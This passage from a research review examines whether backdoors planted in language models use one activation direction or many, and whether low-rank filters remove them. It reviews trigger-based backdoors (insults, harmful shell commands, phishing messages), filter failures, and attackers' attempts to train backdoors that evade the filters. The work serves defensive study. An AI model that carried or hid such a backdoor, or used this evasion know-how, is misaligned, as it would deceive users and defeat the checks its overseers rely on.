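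Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found another kind of concentration. Acting as a defender who doesn't know the trigger, they planted two more backdoors in an already backdoored Qwen2.5-7B, with different triggers and a harmless response. In a two-dimensional map of last-layer activations, inputs with the unknown trigger clustered close to inputs with the two new triggers. In a middle layer, the three groups followed more complicated patterns.

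Lin and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for this than a common backdoor direction. They suggest that training on the new backdoors overwrites the response to the old one, so all three triggers start to produce similar output. Last-layer activations largely reflect what the model is about to write, so similar outputs would bring those activations together even if the model detected the triggers in different ways. The t-SNE map is also weak evidence for the number of directions, because t-SNE is designed to keep neighboring points together and doesn't preserve distances or dimensions.

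Their defense uses and strengthens this effect by adding a training penalty that pulls the activations for the two new triggers together. It then trains the model to answer normally when those triggers are present. This also removed most of the unknown backdoor, leaving an average ASR of 4.41% across their tests. The result is useful to defenders and shows that further training can bring backdoors together, but it doesn't show that they were together at the start.

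One of their measurements shows how much further training can change a backdoor. Before they added their own backdoor, the most important layer for the original one was layer 18, and disrupting one attention head there lowered its ASR by about 40% on average. Afterward, the most important layer was layer 4, and disrupting one head there lowered the ASR by about 94%.

### Does low-rank training explain the result?

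Kim and colleagues trained their main backdoors with rank-8 LoRA adapters. Mahmoud and colleagues did too, except for one backdoor that they planted by editing weights. The results may therefore show only that low-rank training produces backdoors that a low-rank filter can remove. The triggers and outputs were also mostly simple, and nobody tried to disperse the signal. These objections apply to some of the studies more than others.

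| Study | Training without low-rank adapters? | Triggers that vary? | Open-ended outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | For one of the six backdoors | No | No |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | For the backdoor planted by editing weights | No | Yes, in several cases |
| Karayalçin and colleagues | Apparently, since they mention no adapters | Yes, for several attacks | No, a single class |
| *ProjLens* | Yes, but only in the projector | Yes, such as noise or painting style | In one of four cases |
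| Lin and colleagues | Yes, in several cases | No | In some cases |

The objection about adapters is weaker than it sounds, because low-rank training may favor a concentrated signal but doesn't force it into one direction. A rank-8 adapter can add up to eight dimensions to what one matrix writes, while NEEDLE deleted only one direction per layer. Kim and colleagues also put adapters on every attention and MLP matrix. Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers with two writing matrices each, so the adapters could write directly into as many as 34 × 2 × 8 = 544 dimensions by the last layer. The original matrices can then spread these changes further.

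Kim and colleagues also tested the objection directly by planting the insult backdoor with the made-up word again, this time updating all of the language model's weights. NEEDLE reduced the ASR from 100% to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen, compared with 3% and 2% for the versions with adapters. They used more training data for the new versions, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but NEEDLE still filtered the backdoor after they removed the limit on rank. *ProjLens* similarly found that the harmful part of a diffuse update was mostly concentrated. These results may not generalize to all backdoors, though. No shared feature cut the ASR by more than 42% for the one backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues planted by editing weights. That backdoor may depend on other features, or on more of them.

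The simplicity of the task may explain this better than the adapters do. If every poisoned sample pairs the same trigger with the same response, every sample pushes the weights in much the same way, even in full fine-tuning, and one signal is enough for all of them.

A fixed response also makes a backdoor easier to filter near the output. Suppose a model recognizes its trigger through eight different directions in eight different contexts, but always replies "You are stupid!". When it writes that reply, its activations must favor the same few words in every context. NEEDLE measures its direction while the model is writing, so it could catch this shared signal even if the earlier signal was spread across several directions. The low ASRs therefore show that the backdoors depend on a few filterable directions at some layer, but not at every layer.

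Backdoors with open-ended outputs are a better test, because their signal has no fixed sentence to converge on. The jailbreak and unsafe-advice backdoors of Mahmoud and colleagues can produce many different answers, but intervening on a single feature cut their attack success rates by 98% and 81%. These behaviors may also pass through a bottleneck, such as a general decision to comply. No study here combines all three harder conditions: a varying trigger, an open-ended response, and a language model whose weights were all trainable.

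In all of these studies, the attackers wanted a backdoor that worked, and once one direction was enough, they had no reason to use more. Mahmoud and colleagues came closest to creating such a reason when they deleted the shared features' directions from the activations while a model trained on poisoned data. If training could easily build the backdoor along other directions, this should have made little difference. On Qwen3-8B, however, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 3% for the jailbreak backdoor, from 100% to 0% for the "watching" backdoor and from 100% to 8.6% for the sentiment backdoor. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent. Training had many other directions available and mostly did not use them, but it lasted for only one pass through the data, and nothing in it rewarded searching for them.

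## Where have hidden behaviors been found spread over many components or directions?

Most of the backdoors in those deletion experiments came from briefly fine-tuning a finished model. Gaperon's developers instead mixed the triggers for its language switches into the pretraining text, so training could change every weight and no adapter limited the rank of the changes. In February, May and September 2026, researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, published three studies of how these triggers work. Their findings seem to conflict on how spread out the mechanism is.

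### How Gaperon assembles the French signal

In a study published in May, Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger with activation patching, which copies activations between two runs of the same model. In one run, the prompt ends with the trigger and the model favors French. In the other, random noise replaces the trigger's nine tokens and the model favors English. The researchers then repeated the noisy run with one component's activation restored from the triggered run. A component recovers 100% of the effect if restoring its activation brings the gap between the French and English scores back to its size in the triggered run.

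Restoring the whole residual stream at the trigger's last token recovered only 1% of the effect at layer 3, but the recovered share rose steeply over the next few layers. The signal must therefore reach that position between layers 3 and 7. The researchers then restored the 128 attention heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time. The best head recovered 2% to 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the trigger's nine tokens were in a random order, all 128 heads had almost no effect.

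These small numbers are evidence against redundancy among the heads. If any one head wrote a sufficient copy of the signal, restoring that head should have brought back most of the French. None came close, so the heads seem to build the signal jointly. The test may understate each head's contribution, though, because everything around the restored head is still corrupted.

After layer 7, the signal stays at the last token and few components add to it. Restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% on average, but the result varied so much between prompts that the role of this attention layer is unclear. The MLP in the final layer accounts for about 62% of the effect, because it turns the signal into higher scores for French words.

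Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, mainly because the probes for French miss it there. The geometric evidence is weaker. They estimated the natural direction by averaging the differences in activations between 30 French sentences and their English versions, but beyond layer 5 these differences varied so much that their average meant little. They acknowledge that layers 16 to 29 have no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to.

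A filter that deleted a model's "French direction" might therefore miss this backdoor. But a defender who knows the trigger can measure the trigger difference directly, without knowing how the model represents ordinary French.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues report a possible parallel in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, where they trained a few hundred backdoored models and concluded that a backdoor that suppresses refusals seems unrelated to the direction the model normally uses for refusing. Their evidence is that the length of the refusal direction at each layer hardly changed in most of the models. This is weak evidence about whether the backdoor acts along that direction, since a trigger could do so without changing the direction's length on ordinary prompts.

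### Do the three Gaperon studies conflict?

In February, Lasnier and colleagues found a more localized mechanism. At most ten heads stood out in each of the three model sizes, and many of the same heads stood out for both French and German. Their overlap measures imply that three to six of the top ten trigger heads were also among the top ten for ordinary text in the same language, whereas chance would give almost none.

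The two studies mostly examined different stages. Kulumba and colleagues give detailed results for individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, where the model combines the trigger's words. The three heads that Lasnier and colleagues single out for French in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. Lasnier and colleagues also tested the network layer by layer and found that the trigger signal forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through. That is roughly layers 2 to 8 in a 32-layer model, which agrees with the later study by Kulumba and colleagues.

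Unlike Lasnier and colleagues, Kulumba and colleagues found that attention contributed little in the late layers. Differences in method could explain this. Lasnier and colleagues used fake Latin phrases as the comparison, not noise, and scored the first token of a real French continuation. They also patched in each head's average output over many triggered prompts. Averaging preserves output that is the same in every prompt but weakens output that changes with context. This method would therefore be expected to find consistent heads, and its result doesn't show that the whole signal is consistent.

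Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text after the German trigger. It had no significant effect for French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models because they were trained on so much of it. The models may have other ways to produce French at this stage, including the final MLP.

Antoun and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate features that recognize the trigger, features that carry its effect forward and features that reflect the chosen language. At layer 15, intervening on selected features from one SAE could nearly stop the switch to French, and another feature in the same SAE could start it. Adding that feature's direction when the prompt had no trigger produced French 89% of the time.

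In the final layer, by contrast, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but most of its activity came from text without the trigger. Deleting the selected features did not reduce the switching (the rate went from 71% to 77%), and adding any of them produced French at most 3% of the time. The features there mostly reflected a choice already made in earlier layers. A defender who tested only the final layer could wrongly conclude that no small set of directions controls the backdoor.

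The French and German triggers also share part of their representation. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of the 27 layers suitable for comparison had at least one feature that reliably detected both triggers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, none of the ten suitable layers had such a feature.

Together, the three studies describe a signal that many attention heads jointly produce, that a few features in the middle of the network can control, and that ends in the components the model uses for ordinary language.

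### Many components can write one direction

The number of heads that write a signal is not the number of directions a filter has to delete. Suppose ten heads contribute to the trigger difference δ on a prompt p:

δ(p) = a₁(p)c₁ + a₂(p)c₂ + … + a₁₀(p)c₁₀

Here cⱼ is the vector that head j writes, and aⱼ(p) is how strongly the head writes it on prompt p. If the heads all write along one direction, or along different directions in fixed proportions, δ is like the fixed signal in the earlier example, and a rank-1 filter removes it. δ spans more than one direction only when the heads write along different directions in proportions that change from prompt to prompt. If ten heads each write a fixed vector, δ can span at most ten independent directions.

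Counting components can also underestimate the number of directions. Each attention head in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon can write into as many as 128 dimensions, so a backdoor that depended on a single head could still need many directions.

Activation patching measures each head's average effect on the output, so it does not show whether the proportions change. The singular values of the trigger differences just after layer 7 would show that directly. The SAE results are some indirect evidence that one direction dominates by layer 15.

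### Several backdoors in one model

If different backdoors depend on the same components, removing one might remove others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They aimed to give each model eight backdoors. Two switch the output language, two make the text positive or negative, two change it to upper or lower case, and two print a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, they briefly trained the model on text in which the trigger appears but nothing unusual follows.

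In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also removed the French one, while removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one nearly intact. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon, removing either of the original language switches removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both switches, even though the researchers had added it after pretraining. The same amount of training on clean text did not have this effect.

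Fixed-sentence backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B kept an attack success rate (ASR) near 100%, although the researchers removed other kinds of backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the fixed-sentence backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Such a mechanism would not necessarily involve more directions. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the insult "You are stupid!" was also a fixed sentence, and deleting one direction per layer almost eliminated it.

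To explain when removing one backdoor also weakened another, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each attention head's and MLP's activations changed during a removal, on prompts containing a given trigger. They compared the resulting profiles by summing the absolute differences. The target backdoor's remaining attack success rate tended to be lower when a removal's profile was closer to the profile from removing the target directly. The average rank correlation between this distance and the remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

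This shows that the removals affected similar components, but it doesn't show whether the backdoors used similar directions, because the profile records only how far a component's activation moved, not which way. All eight triggers were also sequences of three rare words, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that form.

The sentiment backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues planted by editing weights may also be spread out. None of their five shared features cut its attack success rate by more than 42%, and they suggest "more distributed mechanisms" as one possible reason. Adding a direction from a probe for misaligned behavior on clean prompts produced the wrong label every time, but subtracting it on triggered prompts lowered the attack success rate by only 1%.

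A redundant encoding could produce this pattern, because a direction can be enough to start a behavior without being necessary for it. But the pattern isn't proof of redundancy. In the fine-tuned version of the same backdoor, the same probe direction also started the behavior every time and barely stopped it (3.8%), even though the trigger relied mainly on one other feature. The inductive backdoor that the shared features failed to control also turned out to be controlled by other features.

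### Deleting directions alone and together

A better test is to delete each direction alone and then all of them together. The table shows invented results for two backdoors, each using two orthogonal directions, u and v, at the same layer.

| Invented ASRs | Redundant, v kept | Redundant, v deleted | Dispersed, v kept | Dispersed, v deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u kept | 98% | 96% | 98% | 50% |
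| u deleted | 95% | 2% | 48% | 2% |

In the redundant backdoor, either direction is enough to produce the behavior, so the attack success rate (ASR) stays high until the defender deletes both. Deleting one direction lowers the ASR by 2 or 3 points, while deleting both lowers it by 96. The dispersed backdoor uses direction u in about half of all contexts and direction v in the rest. Deleting either one disables the backdoor on about half of the triggered prompts, and the two separate drops in ASR add up to roughly the drop from deleting both. If the behavior needed both directions at once, deleting either one would bring the ASR close to zero.

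With more than two directions, the test needs another step. Suppose eight directions each add one unit to a total, and the behavior appears when the total reaches five. Deleting any one direction doesn't stop the behavior and deleting all eight does, just as in a redundant encoding, but no single direction is enough to produce the behavior. To check whether any single direction is enough, the defender has to delete all the directions except one, see whether the behavior survives, and repeat this for each direction.

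The test also needs two controls: deleting the same number of random directions, to measure how much of the effect comes from general damage, and running ordinary prompts, to check whether the model still works. Even with these controls, the test covers only the directions the defender has found. If the backdoor in the first half of the table had a third copy that was sufficient on its own, all four of its ASRs would stay high, and u and v would look irrelevant.

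Antoun and colleagues made part of this comparison by deleting up to ten selected SAE features, both together and individually. The table shows how many percentage points the switching rate fell in some of their strongest runs.

| Trigger and model | Layer | Best single feature | All selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 8 billion parameters | 15 | 67 | 79 |
| German, 8 billion parameters | 15 | 90 | 92 |
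| German, 1 billion parameters | 12 | 60 | 86 |

One feature accounts for most of the joint effect, whereas in a redundant encoding even the best single feature would have had little effect. The gap between the single-feature effect and the joint effect is largest for the smaller model's German trigger, which suggests that at least one other feature also carries part of that signal.

However, the method could have missed redundant copies. To delete a feature, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it, minus that feature, which also removed anything the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the French run, the SAE targeted only one active feature per token, so it may well have discarded other copies before the test began. The results are therefore evidence against redundancy only within the part of the activation that the SAE kept.

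In some cases, SAE reconstruction stopped the backdoor without any deletion. Two SAEs trained on text without the triggers lowered the rate of triggered French to 16% and of triggered German to 0%. These SAEs seem to act like a nonlinear bottleneck filter trained on clean text. But some SAEs trained on text with many triggers also lowered the French rate to 0%, so poor reconstruction may explain the drops better than the absence of triggers.

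### Refusal uses several directions

Refusing harmful requests is the best-studied behavior that is more spread out than these backdoors. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. A good direction had to cause refusals when added to the model's activations on harmless requests, prevent refusals of harmful requests when removed, and otherwise leave the model's responses to harmless requests unchanged.

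They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are orthogonal unit vectors and no λ is negative. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. In the Qwen2.5 family, the higher-dimensional cones worked better in larger models, and in every size some directions became much less effective as the cone grew.

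Deleting just one direction in a cone of refusal directions can stop refusals, which should not happen if the others are independent backups. A cone is therefore not the same as a redundant encoding, even though adding any of its directions can start a refusal, as redundancy would require.

Directions that are orthogonal at one layer can still affect each other at later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting one refusal direction made later activations point less strongly along another, orthogonal one, and vice versa. They therefore defined a stricter condition than orthogonality, called representational independence. Two directions meet it if deleting either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

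Several directions approximately met this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting the first one made the model comply with roughly a third of harmful requests. Deleting more of them together steadily raised compliance, and deleting four or more raised it above the level reached by deleting the usual average-difference direction. Deleting several average-difference directions from different layers did not raise compliance further, which suggests that they were mostly different estimates of the same direction.

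Each independent direction therefore seems to control part of the refusal behavior. This is closer to the dispersed case in the invented example than to the redundant case, where single deletions have almost no effect.

Kim and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-4B also suggest that the four refusal directions are not redundant. Deleting all four lowered the refusal rate by less than the sum of the drops from deleting the main direction and the other three separately. If the directions were redundant, deleting them together would have lowered the rate by much more than that sum. General damage to the model may account for part of each drop.

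Refusal seems more likely than a typical backdoor to be spread over many components or directions. Developers train models to refuse many kinds of request, in many phrasings, while the backdoors in most experiments pair one fixed trigger with one response. A backdoor with a broad trigger and varied responses might also be more spread out, but the refusal studies don't test this.

### When later layers compensate

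McGrath and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer partly compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally reduce the probability of the model's most likely next token. The compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have encouraged backups.

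Researchers now call this self-repair, and it could let a backdoor survive a filter if a later layer held another copy of the signal. But a later component could also appear to compensate because it normally counteracts the signal and stops doing so once the signal is gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this second mechanism explains self-repair.

They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the core's signal with a number λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer separates true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. Within this range, the contribution of a later component followed nearly a straight line:

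E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with a negative slope γ, called a counterweight, opposes the core in proportion to the core's signal. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had reported backup heads, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

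Suppose the core adds 10 to the score of a planted behavior and a counterweight subtracts 3, for a net score of 7. If a filter deletes the core's signal, the counterweight's −3 disappears too, and the score falls to 0. The behavior stops, although the drop of 7 understates the core's contribution of 10. A real backup, unlike the counterweight, would have a large positive "own" term, because it would still support the behavior at λ = 0.

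In the models with two core neurons, disturbing both changed the later components more than disturbing either one alone. For small disturbances, the change was larger than the two separate effects combined. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this excess to the undisturbed neuron, which still carries part of the signal when only the other is disturbed. This resembles the redundant pattern in the deletion test, but they measured how the counterweights responded, not whether the answer survived.

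The experiments cover one task at one token position and include no backdoors. Gaperon shows little sign of self-repair. Kulumba and colleagues ran the model with ordinary English words in place of the trigger, then used the activation from that run to replace the one at the trigger's last token. This removed about 95% of the French effect at each of the three layers they tested, and later layers did not restore it.

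## What happened when filters were tested on backdoors that may be spread out?

A low-rank filter may still disable a backdoor that many components help to produce, so the surest way to find out whether a backdoor survives is to apply the filter and measure the attack success rate (ASR) again. Three studies have done this, or something close to it, on backdoors that might need more than one direction. All three report some cases where the filter failed, but a filter can fail because it deleted the wrong direction as well as because the backdoor is spread out.

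### Bottleneck filters in GPT-2

Hernandez ran the earliest of these tests in 2024, on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Hernandez trained the model on short children's stories and added samples, under 1% of the total, in which a one-word trigger led to a planted sentence. Three of the five triggers worked, and after them the model wrote the planted sentence word for word more than 90% of the time.

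In each of the 58 experiments, Hernandez placed one filter either in the residual stream or inside an attention or MLP module, trained it on about 30,000 tokens of clean stories, and then collected ten outputs for each trigger.

By Hernandez's rough count, the filter removed the backdoor completely in 10% of cases, partly in 60% and not at all in 30%. When the filter removed it partly, the model could still write two or three words of the planted sentence or nearly all of it. For example, one planted sentence begins "A great silence lies wildly ahead", but with a filter in place the model wrote "A great silence comes across the meadow" and continued with a story. Averaged over all settings, the three backdoors still produced their exact sentence about half the time.

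Hernandez found that a filter's width made little difference, although a backdoor that survives by using many directions should do better under a wider filter. A filter of width 650 discards only 118 dimensions, while one of width 100 discards 668. One measure was the output's similarity to the planted sentence, which ranges from 1 for an exact copy down to about 0.2 for unrelated text. For the trigger "Alpha", a filter in the residual stream at layer 7 gave average scores of 0.19 at width 100, 0.21 at width 300 and 0.20 at width 650, all of which amount to full removal.

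The training on clean text may therefore have contributed more to the results than the filters' narrowness did. A trained filter can reweight and mix the dimensions it keeps, so training it is a form of fine-tuning. A filter of width 768, trained in the same way, would show the effect of training alone, because it would not have to discard anything. Hernandez did not test one, so the experiments are weak evidence about how many directions these backdoors use.

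Hernandez offers two explanations for the results. The model may store the backdoor, or carry its signal, in several places, so a filter at one place catches only part of it. Alternatively, the filter may both discard dimensions and send later layers something that cancels the backdoor's signal there.

The second explanation responds to Hernandez's puzzling claim that the filters removed backdoors better than zero ablation, which replaces the whole activation at that point with zeros. A filter that only discards dimensions should not beat an edit that discards all of them, and the paper's averages contradict this claim. For "Alpha", the similarity score averaged 0.98 with no filter, 0.72 with a filter, 0.50 with random noise and 0.38 with zero ablation. The text gives the average gaps between the four conditions as 0.26, 0.22 and 0.17, which roughly match these averages if the filter and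 zero ablation are swapped. The text probably has the two labels reversed, which would resolve most of the puzzle.

A filter in the first layer's attention module lowered the score for "Alpha" to 0.22, and one in the last layer's lowered it to 0.21. Zero ablation at the same points left the score at 0.59 and 0.60, so the filters seem to have added something that worked against the backdoor. However, both filter scores come from a list of the filters' best results, and each condition had ten outputs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

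The partial removals fit distributed storage. Hernandez also found that filters in the residual stream tended to work better than filters inside modules. This fits distributed storage too, but it would also happen with a concentrated signal, because anything already in the stream bypasses a filter inside a module.

Hernandez left benchmarks of the model's general abilities to future work. These benchmarks matter because a broken model also stops writing the planted sentence. Some outputs were gibberish, including one in which "Sadly" made up over 90% of the text, and such outputs count as successes under the similarity score.

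### One direction in each module

In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested removal filters on newer and mostly larger models. They studied LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to public models that people share online. The defender has the clean base model and receives the adapter separately, so its matrix product BA contains everything the attacker changed. In the main experiment, the trigger makes Qwen2.5-0.5B recommend a harmful shell command.

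For one module, let z be the input activation averaged over the prompt's tokens. The trigger changes the adapter's contribution to the module's output by

δ = BA(z_trigger − z_clean)

Every δ is a combination of B's columns. These adapters have rank 8, so a single module can spread the signal over eight directions at most, and the experiment could not have found a wider spread there. Fu and Gao computed 72 of these differences, from 12 instructions and six added phrases. They subtracted the average difference, took the main singular direction u of what remained, and replaced B with

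B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

The adapter then can't write along u, but the base model's own output keeps its component along u. This edit is narrower than deleting u from the whole residual stream.

Deleting one direction in each of the model's 168 modules cut the ASR from 60.4% to 0%. The 60.4% is an average over 20 phrases, many of which only resemble the trigger. The exact trigger worked every time before the deletion. On a larger test with new instructions, the ASR fell from 70.3% to 0%. The same filter removed the backdoor from Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters and from a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM model.

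The filter completely stopped the backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B, even though it left the trigger differences at 58% of their original size, or about a third of their energy. If the encoding were redundant, that third could easily have contained enough of a copy to keep the backdoor working.

The experiments also include a clear case of a signal that uses many coordinates but few directions. An adapter passes its input through eight internal channels, one for each column of B. When Fu and Gao removed only the channel that responded most to the trigger, the ASR was still 28.7%, because the signal used several channels at once. Removing a single direction that combined those channels was enough.

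In another test, Fu and Gao deleted one shared direction from all modules with the same output size, and the ASR fell only to 24.2%. The average cosine between the shared direction and a module's own main direction was between 0.08 and 0.14, depending on the group. This is weak evidence of dispersion, because there was little reason to expect a shared direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the modules with 896 outputs include some that write to the residual stream and some that compute attention queries, and the coordinates of these two spaces are unrelated. Even modules that all write to the stream can use different directions whose sum is always the same vector. A defender therefore has to measure the direction separately in each module, much as NEEDLE measures one for each layer.

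The result also depended on which layers were filtered. Deleting the directions only in the last eight of the 24 layers brought the ASR to 0%, while deleting them only in the first eight raised it from 60.4% to 68.8%. In a variant that made equally large edits to each group of layers, filtering the early or middle layers alone also raised the rate of false alarms on clean prompts from 8.3% to as much as 66.7%. Fu and Gao suggest that these edits disrupt the model's general representations but leave the memorized command intact.

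The late-layer result is also evidence against backup copies at different depths. This filter edits only what each adapter module adds, so any signal that the early modules added to the stream would still reach the late layers. That signal was not enough to produce the command without the directions that the late modules add.

### Two payloads, one main direction

Fu and Gao then tried to spread the signal over more directions by training one adapter with two unrelated backdoors. One trigger produced a shell command 75% of the time, and the other always produced a phishing message in Chinese. The main direction still held 81% of the energy and the next held 10%, for an effective rank of about 1.5. Deleting only the main direction in each module reduced both backdoors' ASRs to 0%.

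The earlier example with eight varying copies had about the same effective rank but usually survived a rank-1 filter, so the low rank alone did not guarantee this result. If Fu and Gao subtracted the average difference here too, the 81% also excludes any part of the signal that all the differences share.

Fu and Gao interpret the main direction as a switch that replaces the normal reply with a memorized template. On this interpretation, both backdoors need the switch, whatever the template contains. This is consistent with the features that Mahmoud and colleagues found in several unrelated backdoors, and it would explain why adding payloads did not add many directions. The ASR of an adapter with five triggers and five payloads also fell, from 62.9% to 0%.

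They also tested attackers who tried to train around the filter. One attempt produced a working backdoor, but the filter removed it completely. In the more aggressive attempts, the model never learned the backdoor. These results cover only a few attempts on one small model with rank-8 adapters, so they don't show that evasion is impossible.

### Measuring the direction without the trigger

Fu and Gao found that the defender doesn't need the trigger. When they measured the differences with polite phrases such as "thank you" instead, they got nearly the same directions and removed most of the backdoors.

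The reason is that every change in the prompt has to pass through the same narrow adapter. The matrix B has singular values σ₁ > σ₂ ≥ …, each with an input direction vᵢ and an output direction uᵢ. It stretches the part of its input along v₁ by σ₁ and every other part by σ₂ or less. If the input change makes an angle θ with v₁, the output makes an angle φ with u₁ such that

tan φ ≤ (σ₂/σ₁) tan θ

For the main backdoor, the median ratio σ₂/σ₁ was 0.67, so an input change at 45° to v₁ produces an output change within 34° of u₁. Taking the main singular direction over many polite phrases gives a more accurate estimate of u₁, with a median cosine of 0.92. The polite phrases therefore reveal the adapter's strongest output direction, which the backdoor also used in these adapters.

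This works less well when the trigger is a style of sentence. In each row of the table, the defender used only polite phrases to choose the directions. The last column shows the results of a stronger edit that removes six directions from both sides of the adapter.

| Trigger | ASR before | After deleting one direction per module | After the six-direction edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase at the end | 100% | 0% | 0% |
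| Natural business phrases | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clause at the start or in the middle | 83.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Double negatives | 100% | 54.2% | 0% |
| Two clauses that must appear together | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Fu and Gao attribute the 54.2% to dispersion. They say the double negatives spread the signal over several of the adapter's dimensions because they rewrite the whole sentence. This is plausible, since the trigger's words change from sentence to sentence. But the filter may instead have deleted the wrong direction, because a double negative could act mainly along a single direction that "thank you" hardly affects. The adapter's weights also don't look unusually dispersed, with a σ₂/σ₁ ratio of 0.70, slightly below the 0.71 of the adapter whose ASR fell to 8.3%. Fu and Gao don't report results for a rank-1 filter measured from the double negatives themselves, which would be the obvious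 comparison.

The 0% in the last column can't settle the question, because the stronger edit removes most of the adapter. It deletes six output directions from B and six input directions from A, leaving at most two of the adapter's eight dimensions. Deleting the whole adapter also gives an ASR of 0%. Results for two, three, four and five directions would show whether the ASR falls gradually, but the paper gives only the two extremes for this trigger.

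### The backdoor that hardly changed

The filter failed almost completely on one model, Spark-X2.6-4B. It lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) only from 17.5% to 16.2%, and the exact trigger still worked every time.

Fu and Gao ruled out the base model as the cause, because deleting the adapter brought the ASR to 0%. Noise in the measured directions also seemed an unlikely cause, since the directions had a cosine similarity across samples of 0.87 on Spark and 0.93 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They then scaled down the whole matrix B. The exact trigger's ASR was 91.7% at 0.7 times the original size, 25% at 0.5 and 0% at 0.3. They conclude from this that the model spreads the backdoor redundantly across all eight dimensions.

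The scaling test doesn't support that conclusion by itself. Suppose the behavior appears whenever later layers receive a signal of at least 1. If a single direction carries a signal of strength 2.5, the behavior stops once B is scaled below 0.4 of its original size. If eight directions each carry a separate copy of strength 2.5, it stops at the same point, because the scaling shrinks every copy equally. The test measures how far the signal exceeds the threshold, and that margin is the same in both cases.

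But strength alone can't explain why the rank-1 filter failed. If the signal lay along one direction and the filter deleted that direction, none of the signal would remain, however strong it was. So either the signal also uses other directions or the filter deleted the wrong one.

The scaling results give a rough idea of how inaccurate the filter's direction would have to be to explain the result. Shrinking the signal to 70% lowered the ASR slightly, but the filter left the ASR at 100%, so it probably left more than 70% of the signal that later layers use. If the signal has a single true direction, deleting a direction with cosine c to it leaves a share 1 − c² of the signal along the true direction, so c would have to be below about 0.55. The filter's direction would then be a poor estimate of the true one, but this is possible. The result would also fit a signal with eight equal and independent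 parts, because deleting one would leave seven-eighths of the total energy.

A poor estimate can pass Fu and Gao's consistency check, because a measurement can be consistent and still miss what the model uses. In Gemma, for example, Kim and colleagues' filter removed the insult backdoor when it used directions measured during the response, but not when it used directions from the last prompt token. Fu and Gao measure their directions on the prompt, before the model begins to write. This worked for six of their seven configurations, but Spark may, like Gemma, need directions measured during the response.

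Redundancy is a stronger claim, because each dimension would have to be enough to produce the behavior alone. Fu and Gao didn't test this by keeping one direction at a time and deleting the rest. They also report no singular values for Spark and no results for filters of rank 2 to 8. Spark is this study's best candidate for a backdoor that survives a narrow filter because of its structure, but choosing the wrong direction to filter would also explain the published numbers.

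### What else the filter removes

A filter that works without the trigger can't distinguish a backdoor from anything else the adapter has learned. Fu and Gao showed this with a harmless adapter that had taught the model to give short replies, averaging 56 characters. Filtering raised the average to 119, most of the way back to the base model's 141. They therefore recommend checking an adapter for suspicious behavior before filtering it.

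Poisoned adapters can lose useful behavior in the same way. In one, the ordinary task was to begin each answer with a fixed heading, and the backdoor replaced that heading with another. The filter removed the backdoor but cut the share of correctly formatted answers from 100% to 86%. The main filtered model lost less on a general test of 300 multiple-choice questions, scoring 38.3% compared with the base model's 38.7%. The base model's score was so low, though, that some damage could go unnoticed.

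This overlap also limits methods designed to protect ordinary behavior. Fu and Gao ran an adapted version of NEEDLE, which protects the main direction of the adapter's output on clean prompts. On their larger test, it lowered the ASR from 70.3% to only 33.5%. The trigger direction and the protected direction lie in the same eight-dimensional space, and their squared cosine averaged 0.55. The edit deleted only the part of the trigger direction orthogonal to the protected direction, so it left about 55% of the energy along the trigger direction in place.

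Kim and colleagues' original edit avoids this problem because it leaves the module's output with no component along the backdoor direction. It also protects directions for refusal, which overlapped much less with the backdoor in their main example. The 33.5% therefore measures the drawback of protecting a direction that the backdoor shares. Fu and Gao's own filter removed the backdoor by deleting one direction per module, so the 33.5% is not evidence that the backdoor uses many directions.

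### Filtered backdoors are easier to relearn

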